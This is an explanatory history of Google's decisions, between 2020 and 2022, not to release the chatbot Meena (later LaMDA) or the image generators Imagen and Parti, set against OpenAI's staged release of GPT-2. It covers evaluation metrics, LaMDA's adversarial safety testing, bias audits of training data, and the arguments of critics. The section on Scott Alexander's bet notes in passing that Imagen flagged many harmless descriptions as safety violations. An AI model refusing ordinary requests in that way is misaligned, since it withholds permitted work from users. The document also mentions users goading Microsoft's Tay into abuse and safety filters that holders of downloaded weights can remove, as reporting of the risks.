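# Google's decisions not to release Meena, Imagen and Parti, 2020 to 2022

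## What it means to release an AI model, and how OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019

Between January 2020 and June 2022, Google published papers on three AI models and did not let the public use any of them. Meena was a chatbot, and Imagen and Parti turned written descriptions into pictures. Google cited safety, bias and possible misuse. It began to release similar systems after OpenAI, a smaller rival, released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. People still argue over how much of Google's earlier restraint was due to principle and how much to the lack of a competitor.

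The debate over withholding AI models began before Meena. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator, GPT-2, and held back the full version for nine months. Less than three months after OpenAI released that version, Google decided not to release Meena.

### What a developer can release

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a computer has adjusted repeatedly until the model predicts text or draws pictures well. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size. Running it also requires software, and outsiders who want to build a similar model need to know what data and training method the developer used. A developer can publish any of these pieces and withhold the others.

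| What the developer publishes | What outsiders can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| Paper | Learn the method; attempt a copy, if they have the data and the computing power |
| Sample outputs | See results that the developer picked |
| Test prompts | Run the same test on other models and compare |
| Public demo | Type in requests and see the responses, within the developer's filters |
| Programming interface | Send requests from their own software, and sometimes adapt the model to a task |
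| Code | Repeat the training, or run a model whose weights they hold |
| Training data | Search it for bias and objectionable material; train another model on it |
| Weights | Run, study and alter the model on their own machines |

A company releases an AI model when it lets outsiders use it, through a demo, a programming interface or the model's weights. A company that publishes only a paper and sample outputs has withheld the model.

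A demo runs on the developer's own computers, so the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse, block a user or shut the demo down. It cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them, because anyone who has downloaded the file can copy it and pass it on. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) adds that misuse of downloaded models is hard to track and that people who hold the files can more easily disable safety controls such as content filters. Vetting the people who get the file helps somewhat, but one of them may share it. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers ahead of a planned release of the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

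This kind of control greatly limits what outside researchers can learn about a model. With a demo, they can do little more than try inputs and look at outputs. They learn even less from samples. Solaiman warns that the developer of an image model may show only animals or human silhouettes, which would prevent outsiders from learning how the model depicts people. Google's Imagen is at the closed end of Solaiman's six-step scale from fully closed to fully open, even though Google published a paper about it.

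### GPT-2, February to November 2019

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages only to predict the next word. Given an opening, it could continue for a page or more in coherent prose, but not reliably. About half its attempts on familiar topics were reasonable, and it sometimes wrote of fires burning under water. In its announcement of 14 February, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared people might use such a tool to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It therefore withheld the training data and code and the full model's weights. It published a paper, a much smaller model, and the code for generating text from it.

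In May OpenAI called the approach staged release and described it as the gradual release of a family of models, with a pause after each to see how people used it. The four models had 124 million parameters (February), 355 million (May), 774 million (August) and 1,558 million (November). OpenAI's earliest posts put the first three at 117, 345 and 762 million. Partners in universities and the security field got the larger versions early, under agreement. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 survey, describes the purpose as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

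OpenAI knew that how much time it gained by delaying GPT-2 depended on how soon someone else built an equivalent model. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May partly because it believed many others could already train a model of similar ability. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some groups were also cautious about release. The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington, for example, released Grover, a comparable text generator, in stages.

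Others set out to release full-sized copies of GPT-2 before OpenAI released the original. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release his on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but in August OpenAI wrote that no model of that size was public yet. Later that month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, and their colleagues posted the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version for anyone to download. *OpenGPT-2* observed that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to replicate. The team had also rebuilt the training data, and people were still downloading that dataset close to 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). OpenAI's staged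 release therefore delayed public access to a model of GPT-2's full size by roughly half a year, and the copy came out about two months before the original.

OpenAI and its partners used the time for research. In the August post, OpenAI cited a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had first selected the better GPT-2 articles. By November the Cornell team had compared the models with each other. Readers rated the credibility of text from the largest model 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter one. OpenAI treated the small difference between the two largest models as a reason to release the largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write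 propaganda, testing this with white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in real use would likely need at least 99.9% accuracy.

OpenAI wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or cases. This is limited evidence of safety, because OpenAI could not know of every threat, as it acknowledged, and spammers have no reason to disclose which program they used. The lack of strong evidence also does not show whether the caution worked or whether there was little risk to begin with. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February announcement, discussed the question five years later in remarks that Willison (2024) reproduced. He said it is hard to foresee which harms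 will occur and how severe they will be, and called this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined risks to justify policy today.

### The case against OpenAI, and its reply

OpenAI had called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a product tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. The digital-rights group EFF called the comparison misplaced because no maker could repair society's exposure to fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing. The objection about the date lost much of its force once OpenAI adopted a schedule of sorts in May. The other objection still stands, because if the public has to adapt, it needs to see the model.

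Many researchers objected on behalf of open science. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reported that the decision "rankled many" because nobody could replicate the results without the code and training details. It added that the two Brown students had replicated them anyway, with no background in language modelling. Withholding the model slowed researchers but did not stop them, and it could only have slowed a determined abuser with money for computing.

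Some people also suspected that OpenAI wanted the publicity. The press played up the story. The Independent reported it as *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), whereas OpenAI had written of its decision to withhold the full model that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Still, outsiders could not check how dangerous the full model was, because they had only test scores and samples that OpenAI said it had chosen by hand.

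OpenAI's reply was modest, and most of it was already in the February post. OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the work, but expected the delay to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss publication norms, as biotechnology and computer security had long done. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out the case for release, but even its writer declined to say that OpenAI had been wrong.

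### Other companies' practice by early 2020

The episode did not lead to a common release practice. Google described Meena in January 2020 but offered no demo. In *Curve-fitting conversation with Meena*, Clark compared that decision with OpenAI's staged release, Microsoft's handling of the chatbot model DialoGPT, and the chip maker NVIDIA's secrecy about its Megatron language model.

Microsoft trained DialoGPT on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. Its researchers filtered out offensive language with a blocklist and excluded many of the site's rougher forums, but the model still sometimes produced toxic replies. Microsoft released the weights and training code but withheld the code that generates replies, "owing to occasional toxic outputs" (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, *DialoGPT*, 2019). Invited users could try a demo with toxicity controls. Clark interpreted withholding the code as an attempt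 to discourage opportunistic misuse, and it can hardly have done more than that. Microsoft could not recall the weights, and a competent programmer could write the missing code, since DialoGPT shares GPT-2's design and OpenAI had already published code for generating text from GPT-2.

NVIDIA's largest version of Megatron had 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. Clark wrote that the company had alluded to such models without releasing any parts of them. This was true of the trained model's weights, which NVIDIA kept, but the company had put the training code online. No debate like the one over GPT-2 followed.

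In a review of the years 2018 to 2022, Solaiman found that developers mostly released their models openly until GPT-2, and that closed or limited access became more common afterwards, especially for large models from large companies. Google and its sister company DeepMind accounted for more of the closed systems than anyone else. The timing does not prove that GPT-2 set the example, because models also grew more capable and more expensive in those years, which gave companies commercial reasons not to release them.

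### Google's position before Meena

OpenAI had worried about what strangers would do with its weights. A company with a chatbot also had to worry about reputational risk, the harm to its standing when its own product says something wrong or offensive. On Wednesday 23 March 2016, Microsoft put an experimental bot named Tay on Twitter. Users goaded Tay into racist and abusive posts, and Microsoft took it offline within about a day. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that by Friday Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, was apologising for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". Microsoft never lost control of the model and could switch it off at will, but people had already seen and copied the posts. A demo therefore carries reputational risk even when the company doesn't release the weights.

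By then Google had written rules for weighing such risks, the AI Principles it published in 2018. They comprised seven objectives and a list of applications Google would not pursue, and the company called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research as well as its products. It revised them in 2025. The second objective was to "avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias", and under it Google promised to try to avoid unjust impacts on people, particularly those related to traits such as race, gender and religion. The third was that AI should "be built and tested for safety", and under it Google wrote, "We will design our AI systems to be appropriately cautious". The seventh committed Google to limiting harmful or abusive uses and to considering whether a technology was unique or generally available, much as OpenAI did when it judged what others could already build.

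Google's principles do not settle whether to release a given model. They set no threshold for bias or safety, and words like "appropriately" leave the judgement to the reviewer. The safety clause covers testing in constrained environments and monitoring after deployment, which suits a limited release at least as well as no release. In the same document, Google promises to share knowledge and open-source code.

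Google came closer to a policy on withholding in January 2019, a month before GPT-2. *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*, its white paper for policymakers, said that when a danger is severe and there is no reliable defence, it may be best to hold an application back until "better protection mechanisms" exist. Google preferred to share its research, but first it weighed the benefit against likely abuse, asked whether others were close to the same result, and looked for ways to detect or counter misuse. It had already declined to sell a general facial recognition service on such grounds, and had put constraints on some of the models it shared.

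Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) describes the review of a paper by Google researchers on a system that could learn to imitate a new voice from little data. The reviewers thought the system could help people who had lost their speech, but that faked voices could also be used to deceive people or defeat voice-activated security. They judged the danger limited because the method needed better recordings than are usually available online, and listeners could still tell the copies from real speech. Google approved the paper but had no plans to open-source the models, or the code to create them from arbitrary recordings, "due to the risk of overall harm".

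## Meena and LaMDA: the chatbot Google described but did not release, 2020 to 2022

Google announced Meena on 28 January 2020. Most chatbots of the time handled one kind of task and failed when a user strayed from it, and Google's researchers wanted one that could talk about anything. Daniel De Freitas, a Brazilian-born engineer, started the project in the 20% of his working time that Google let him spend on his own ideas. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models, joined later. Shazeer recalled in a podcast interview, No Priors' *Your AI Friends Have Awoken, with Noam Shazeer* (2023), that De Freitas recruited helpers who were neglecting their own jobs and begged colleagues for their computing quotas.

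### How Meena worked and how Google scored it

Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, 1.7 times as many as GPT-2. Google trained it on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation, split into 867 million examples. Each example paired a reply with up to seven preceding messages, and the model learned only to predict the next word of the reply. In use, Meena generated 20 candidate replies and sent the one it rated most probable.

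To judge the result, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, proposed the Sensibleness and Specificity Average, or SSA. Human judges ask of each reply whether it makes sense and, if it does, whether it is specific to the conversation. If someone says "I love tennis", the answer "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other conversations. An answer that mentions Roger Federer passes both tests. The score is a plain average:

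SSA = (percentage of replies that make sense + percentage that are specific) ÷ 2

Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won a well-known contest for humanlike conversation five times, scored 72% for sense and 40% for specificity, an average of 56%. The specificity question stops a bot from scoring well by being vague. The team built a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". On a fixed set of test conversations, judges found 70% of its replies sensible and none specific, for an average of 35%. In free conversation, Microsoft's DialoGPT averaged 48%, Meena 79%, and people 86%. People lost most of their points on specificity, because they give bland answers when they run out of things to say.

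The team also compared eight versions of Meena and found that those better at predicting the next word had higher SSA scores. The correlation was very strong (R² = 0.93), which suggested that better prediction alone could bring a chatbot close to human conversation.

SSA does not measure harm, so a cruel or bigoted reply can score well if it makes sense and suits the conversation. Judges gave Meena full marks for "Reading's for nerds", which is fairly harmless, but they could not have marked down a harmful reply for being harmful. The researchers also never encouraged testers to provoke the chatbot, and provocation had caused the failure of Microsoft's Tay in 2016.

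Adiwardana and colleagues wrote very little about safety. They had removed messages from the training data if a commercial classifier, a program that sorts text, flagged them as potentially unsafe or offensive. Under the heading "Safety Layer", they wrote one sentence saying that another classifier had screened out potentially sensitive or toxic replies while people were testing the full version. They did not report how often either filter removed text or how much it missed, and their results include no test for bias. Meena therefore scored 79% with the filter on, and readers could not tell how the model behaved without it.

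### The decision of January 2020

Google explained its decision at the end of a blog post, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote that tackling "safety and bias" was a key focus and that because of the challenges involved, "we are not currently releasing an external research demo". Google was still evaluating the risks and benefits of sharing the checkpoint, the file of weights, and "may choose to make it available in the coming months" to help other researchers.

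Google appears never to have released Meena. Researchers at Facebook had to work without the model in April 2020. Doğruöz and Skantze (2022) tested a different chatbot in *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* because the public still had no access to Meena.

Google refused a demo of Meena but left open the release of its weights, perhaps because it worried more about what Meena might say to the public on a Google web page than about misuse by strangers. If misuse had been the main fear, the demo would have been the safer choice, because Google could have shut it down at any time but could never recall released weights. This is only an inference from two sentences, though, and Google may have intended to give the checkpoint to a few researchers it trusted.

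De Freitas, listed first on the blog post as Daniel Adiwardana, was by later accounts one of the people inside Google who most wanted to release the chatbot.

### What outside researchers could do without the model

Google published transcripts of conversations with Meena but did not release the model. In April 2020 Facebook released a rival, BlenderBot, with its weights and the code for adapting and testing it. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020), the paper describing BlenderBot, called releasing models "the most reliable way to enable full insight into their capabilities". The researchers could compare BlenderBot with Meena only by using Google's transcripts.

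Facebook's researchers had crowdworkers hold 100 conversations with each version of BlenderBot, starting with "Hi!" as Google's testers had with Meena. Other people then read a BlenderBot conversation beside a Meena one and said which speaker they would prefer for a long conversation and which sounded more human. These readers preferred the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot by 75% to 25% and found it more human by 65% to 35%. *LEGOEval* (2021), which describes a toolkit for such tests, reports a repeat of the comparison in which the results were 72% to 28% and 68% to 32%.

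These margins are less informative than they look. Google had removed some toxic conversations before publishing the transcripts, which probably made Meena look better. The people in the transcripts knew which chatbot they were talking to, and some greeted it by name. Google also had not released its fixed set of test conversations or the exact wording of its questions to judges, so Facebook could not calculate an SSA score for BlenderBot to compare with Meena's.

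The length of the replies mattered most. Facebook had required BlenderBot's replies to be at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and they averaged about twice the length of Meena's. Without that minimum, the same model tied with Meena at 50% on the first question and lost by 46% to 54% on the second. Nobody outside Google had Meena's weights, so nobody else could lengthen its replies too and rerun the test to see whether Facebook had built a better chatbot or only chosen a better setting.

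Outside researchers could still study the transcripts. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (2020) reports human ratings of Meena's conversations on eighteen qualities, where Google had used two. Raters scored Meena's single replies above those of both Mitsuku and humans, but scored humans higher over whole conversations. But the transcripts cover only what the testers happened to discuss. Doğruöz and Skantze classified the first 50 Meena conversations, and 44 were small talk. So were 49 of the 50 conversations between two humans, which suggests that the cause was the instruction to chat about anything, not the chatbot. To test how a chatbot handled complaints, bad news or persuasion, they needed one they could talk to, so they used BlenderBot. Judges preferred a human partner to BlenderBot in nearly every kind of conversation.

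Outsiders could learn least about safety, because Google had removed the conversations that would have shown the problem. Facebook, in contrast, published some measurements. Its researchers gave a small version of BlenderBot prompts from Reddit, and a classifier flagged 17.8% of the replies as unsafe. After further training on more civil conversations, the figure fell to 9.5%. The classifier flagged 18.5% of replies written by people. Facebook released the weights knowing that the problem remained. The release was not necessarily wise, but it let other researchers check the figures and work on the problem.

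### The requests Google's leaders refused

In March 2023 the Wall Street Journal published an account from inside the company, *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Its main named source on Meena was Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020 and co-wrote the Meena paper. Nemade said the team had wanted to release Meena, if only in a limited form as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, and that Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the AI Principles on safety and fairness.

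De Freitas and Shazeer kept trying, according to people the newspaper did not name. They asked Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, tried to get it into Google Assistant, the voice helper that more than 500 million people used every month, and later asked for a public demo. The Assistant team experimented with using the chatbot to answer questions, but executives did not approve a demo. By then Shazeer had helped move the project to much larger models, and the team had renamed it LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications.

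A Google spokesman replied that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases "for various reasons over the years". He said a research prototype was still far from a dependable product that people could safely use every day, and that Google had to be more thoughtful than smaller startups. This is a good answer to the request about Assistant but a weaker one to the request about outside researchers, who needed a prototype to study and could have helped find its faults.

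The Journal also reported another motive. Current and former employees said that years of controversy had left executives wary of what a public demo could do to Google's reputation and to its search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. One of these controversies came in late 2020, when Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, said the company had fired her because she refused to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA and then complained in an email to colleagues. Google, which was keeping a chatbot of this kind from the public on safety grounds, denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough.

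Google was willing to demonstrate LaMDA publicly without letting outsiders use it. In May 2021, a week after the company promised to double the size of its AI ethics group, chief executive Sundar Pichai presented two prerecorded conversations with LaMDA at Google's annual conference. LaMDA answered as Pluto in one and as a paper airplane in the other. Researchers had prepared the conversations only days before.

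De Freitas and Shazeer were by then preparing to leave Google. Pichai personally asked them to stay and continue working on LaMDA but did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI, which lets users create chatbots and talk to them.

### Shazeer's explanation

Shazeer has given a blunter reason than Google's. In *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), an interview for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, he said that he and De Freitas had realised "there's just too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". He had earlier told No Priors that large companies worry about "launching products that can say anything", and guessed that Google had weighed the risk against what it stood to gain. Both interviewers had a stake in Character.AI, and Shazeer had an interest in making large companies look timid. Fast Company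 reports that he later returned to Google.

His account is compatible with the official one, because an abusive reply hurts both the reader and the company behind the chatbot. But if Google was applying a safety standard, it should have released the chatbot once the chatbot met that standard, whereas if it was weighing risk against gain, it might release one that was no safer once it had more to gain.

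Shazeer was also applying a looser standard. He told Wang that a chatbot doctor would have to be very careful about false information, but a chatbot friend is entertainment and can make things up. He wanted to push the technology ahead right away, not "in 5 years when we solve all the problems". Character.AI put a warning at the top of each chat and an "AI" label beside each character's name, according to The Spokesman-Review's *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi*. Google could have done the same in a demo, which might have kept people from believing what the chatbot invented but would have done little about abuse.

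### LaMDA's safety tests

In January 2022 Google published the paper *LaMDA*. The largest LaMDA model had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena, and Google had trained it on 1.56 trillion words. Unlike the Meena paper, *LaMDA* defined safety, using objectives drawn from Google's AI Principles under which a reply should not create a risk of harm or reinforce unfair bias.

Crowdworkers then held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA. Some were ordinary, some touched on sensitive topics, and in others the workers tried to make the model break the rules. Three other workers checked each reply against every objective. A reply counted as safe only if, for each objective, at least two of the three found no violation. The researchers used most of these ratings to train LaMDA to predict the safety of its own candidate replies, so that it could discard the risky ones and choose the best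 of the rest. They set aside 1,458 turns of provocative conversation for testing.

Larger models held better conversations, but without the extra training they were hardly any safer. The researchers had expected this, because a model that learns only to predict text will also reproduce any unsafe content in that text. Training on the workers' ratings made LaMDA significantly safer, but its replies still fell far short of those that crowdworkers wrote.

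The LaMDA results support Google's caution over Meena. Better prediction had brought Meena close to human scores for conversation, but the results suggest that better prediction would have done little to make it safer. This evidence is indirect, since Google published no safety score for Meena, and it came two years after Google decided not to release the chatbot.

The researchers also found that known sources supported only 73.2% of LaMDA's replies that made claims about the outside world, even though it could consult a search system. In another test, LaMDA played Mount Everest to teach people about the mountain, and about 30% of its replies contained claims that the researchers could not trace to a known source. Google had reason to worry about such errors because its main business is answering questions.

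The safety measure had gaps, most of which the researchers listed. It combined all the objectives into one number, it reflected American norms, and the testers found common faults more easily than rare ones. It could also miss bias that shows only across many replies, such as a model seldom describing a chief executive as a woman. The researchers did not name a score at which LaMDA would be safe enough to release. They called their work a recipe from which Google might eventually make versions fit for products.

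They had also warned that people might ascribe a personality to a chatbot that talks like a human. Within months, Google engineer Blake Lemoine concluded that LaMDA was sentient. He told The Washington Post that it resembled "a 7-year-old, 8-year-old kid that happens to know physics". Fortune (2023) wrote that such models only predict the next word and cannot feel. Google fired Lemoine in 2022 after he published his conversations with LaMDA. The company said that his concerns had no merit and that he had broken its employment and data-security policies.

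Lemoine told the Journal that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022, but dropped the idea when his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. Only Lemoine has said this. If he is right, Google dropped the release because of an internal dispute, not a failed safety test. Later that year, Google let small groups of outsiders try LaMDA in a restricted app called AI Test Kitchen.

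## Imagen and Parti: the image models Google withheld in 2022, and the response

Google announced Imagen in May 2022 and Parti in June. OpenAI had introduced a rival image generator, DALL-E 2, in April and was letting some people use it. Google published a long paper on each of its models but released no code, weights or demo.

### How the models work

Google's researchers trained Imagen to recover pictures to which they had added noise. To make a new picture, it starts with random noise and removes a little at a time, following a written description, until it has an image 64 pixels wide. Two further models enlarge this to 256 and then 1,024 pixels. A separate language model, trained only on text, converts the description into numbers that the image models use. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, found that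 enlarging this language model improved the pictures much more than enlarging the model that generates them.

At each step Imagen estimates the noise twice, once with the description and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

estimate used = estimate without text + w × (estimate with text − estimate without text)

Raising the guidance weight, w, above 1 makes the picture match the description more closely. It also made the colours garish until the researchers found a way to limit extreme pixel values.

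Parti works more like a translation program. In *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022) first trained a program to represent any picture as a grid of 1,024 pieces, each from a fixed vocabulary of 8,192. Parti reads a text description and predicts the pieces one after another, as a chatbot predicts words, and the first program turns them into pixels. The largest version of Parti had 20 billion parameters.

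### How good the pictures were

Researchers usually score such models by Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. They feed 30,000 generated pictures and 30,000 real photographs through an image-recognition network, which represents each picture as a list of numbers. They then work out the average (μ) and the spread (Σ, a covariance matrix) of each set and measure how far apart the sets are:

FID = ‖μ_real − μ_generated‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_generated − 2(Σ_real Σ_generated)^½)

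Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and two sets with the same average and spread would score zero. Imagen scored 7.27, Parti 7.23 and DALL-E 2 10.39. The gap between Google's two models means little, especially because Parti made 16 pictures for each description and another model picked the best match. Real photographs drawn at random from the same collection scored 2.47.

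FID does not measure whether an image matches its description, so Saharia and colleagues also asked people to compare images from different models side by side. These raters preferred Imagen to DALL-E 2 for both realism and match to the description. By their judgment, Google was withholding a better model than the one OpenAI was letting people use.

Google could have released a weaker model first, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Yu and colleagues trained Parti in four sizes, but Google released none of them, including the 750-million-parameter version, whose FID score of 10.71 was close to DALL-E 2's.

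### The reasons Google gave

The first risk that Saharia and colleagues discussed in the Imagen paper was misuse. They wrote that people could use image generators for harassment and to spread misinformation, and that this informed their decision to release neither code nor a demo. They cited a law journal article on deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures or videos of real people, but reported no test of how people might abuse Imagen. In the Parti paper, Yu and colleagues also worried about deepfakes, since people could already mistake generated pictures for photographs. They gave the example of a set of fake holiday photos made with DALL-E 2. They suggested marking every picture with an invisible watermark, but acknowledged that this would not protect people whose likeness appeared without their consent.

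Both teams also had concerns about their training data, which included LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million image and caption pairs collected from the web. In 2021 Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe had audited the set and found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Saharia and colleagues had filtered only part of Imagen's data, and they said the audit contributed to their judgement that the model was unsuitable for public use.

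The Parti team had more direct evidence. Yu and colleagues had heavily filtered their main training data to remove sexual and other "not safe for work" (NSFW) content. They then added LAION-400M in a later stage of training, which improved the model's performance but led it to generate NSFW images in some contexts. They did not report how often. Adding the dataset was a reasonable trade-off for a research prototype, but Google had therefore created part of the problem it cited for withholding Parti.

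The evidence on bias was thinner. Saharia and colleagues found that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes, and that it showed cultural biases in pictures of objects and events. They called these checks small and preliminary, and gave no figures. Yu and colleagues noticed in informal testing that prompts mentioning wedding clothes seemed to produce stereotypically female and Western outfits. Google Research added on Parti's website that the model produced stereotyped pictures of lawyers, flight attendants and homemakers. These findings are plausible given the training data, but without figures nobody could compare the bias in Google's models with that in DALL-E 2, or judge later whether Google had reduced it.

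Saharia and colleagues did publish figures for one weakness, which was that Imagen drew people less well than other things. They showed participants a picture by Imagen beside a real photograph and asked which looked more real. If nobody could tell the difference, participants would choose Imagen's picture half the time. They chose it 39.5% of the time, and 43.9% when the researchers left out descriptions that mentioned people. This is a good reason not to sell a product, but it weakens the argument about deepfakes, because unconvincing pictures of people are harder to pass off as real.

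Bias and bad training data are reasons to withhold a trained model, but the code contains neither, so only the fear of misuse explains why Google withheld that too. On the Imagen website, Google ruled out public use "without further safeguards in place" but did not say which safeguards would be enough. The Parti paper, by Yu and colleagues, did name some possible safeguards, including filters on users' prompts and on the model's output.

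### What Google published instead

The papers described the models, including the size of each part and the length of training, in enough detail for a well-equipped team to attempt a copy. They also introduced two sets of test prompts. DrawBench has 200 prompts, which test skills such as counting objects and placing them correctly. PartiPrompts has more than 1,600, and Yu and colleagues put those about people in a separate category to make it easier for others to study fairness. Outside researchers could run both sets on any model they had access to, but they did not have access to Imagen or Parti.

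Google also published watermarked samples. The Parti team said it had selected the best ones, and it also showed failures, such as a plate with bananas on it when the prompt had asked for none. The researchers were concerned about pictures of people, so they often used animals instead. Bears, wombats and raccoons worked better than geckos or fish, probably because their paws look more like hands. Visitors to Imagen's website could assemble a description from a menu, but the only subjects were a panda, a raccoon, a dog and two breeds of cat. Readers can learn almost nothing from such samples about how a model depicts people.

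### The critics, and what Google could answer

Some developers thought that companies should release their models. Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) lists Meta and Stability AI among the developers that often did. According to Stanford HAI, Joelle Pineau of Meta argued that openness makes developers hold themselves to a higher standard because outsiders will scrutinise their work. She was speaking about AI models in general, but her argument fits Imagen well, because Google left a thorough study of the model's biases to future work and outsiders with access could have started one immediately.

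Others wanted something narrower than a public release. About a week before Google announced Imagen, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) published *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release*, which proposed a review board to develop shared norms for giving outside researchers access to models, data and code. In 2023 Solaiman noted that there was still no standards body for such decisions.

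Saharia and colleagues had partly conceded the point, writing that they would explore a way to balance the value of outside auditing against the risks of "unrestricted open-access". Those risks are a strong argument against posting the weights online, but a weak one against letting a few universities test the model under supervision. The researchers gave no date for any such arrangement.

Birhane objected instead to companies training on such data at all. In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, a newer set of about 2 billion pairs. They ran 16 million captions through a program that detects hateful, targeted or aggressive language. They then had two classifiers of identical design, one trained on each dataset, label photographs of 597 volunteers. The eight possible labels were "human being", four animal labels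 such as "gorilla", and "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

| Result | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Captions flagged by the language detector | 0.298% | 0.344% |
| All photographs labelled "human being" | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| Photographs of Black women labelled "criminal" | 21.2% | 41.3% |
| Photographs of Black men labelled "criminal" | 14.0% | 77.4% |

If the sample is representative, LAION-400M contains more than a million such captions. The classifier results are alarming but less solid, and Birhane and colleagues warned that different labels or a different model design could reverse them. They tested programs that match pictures with text, not image generators. Google also trained Imagen and Parti on the smaller dataset, which did better on every measure here. Keeping a dataset private does not make it cleaner, since a classifier that OpenAI had trained on private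 data chose "human being" for only 13.4% of the photographs.

Birhane and colleagues also criticised the Imagen and Parti papers directly, accusing Google of describing its training data in a few lines, citing other people's audits when discussing its problems, and never explaining how it had built its private datasets. Both teams did name LAION-400M as a source, and Saharia and colleagues credited the 2021 audit and warned others against putting such models into products without close attention to the data. But more than half of the image-text pairs used to train Imagen, about 460 million, came from Google's internal datasets, which outsiders could not audit.

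### A bet that depended on access to Imagen

The blogger Scott Alexander found it hard to test a withheld model. In June 2022 he bet a commenter $100 that within three years an image generator could follow complicated descriptions, such as a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the model would get five descriptions and ten attempts at each, and Alexander would win if it drew at least three of the scenes correctly in every detail. Because the best model might be closed to the public, either side could ask someone with access for help.

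That September Alexander obtained pictures from Imagen and announced that he had won. Imagen did not generate pictures of people, so the pictures showed robots instead. According to his original post, quoted in the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Google Imagen*, it also flagged a surprising number of the harmless descriptions as safety violations. Readers disputed his verdict. Edwin Chen, who ran a company that evaluates AI output, asked his staff to judge the pictures, and they accepted only one of the five scenes. Alexander withdrew his claim. He won in June 2025 with pictures from OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o.

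Readers could argue about the pictures Alexander had posted, but they could not run the descriptions again to see whether he had been unlucky. This version of Imagen was also blocked from drawing people, so nobody could have used it to check Google's findings about skin colour and gender. The block suggests that Google had working safeguards within four months of announcing the model. A public demo with the same restrictions would have avoided most of the dangers Google had linked to pictures of people, although it would have annoyed users by rejecting harmless requests.

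### Whether the feared harms were real

On 22 August 2022, three months after Google announced Imagen but declined to release it, Stability AI released the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion for anyone to download. Stability AI had trained the model on LAION data and included a filter for sexual images that users could remove.

Within months of Stable Diffusion's release, outside researchers found that it amplified stereotypes about race and gender, a problem similar to the one Google had described in its own models. The researchers could measure this because anyone could run Stable Diffusion.

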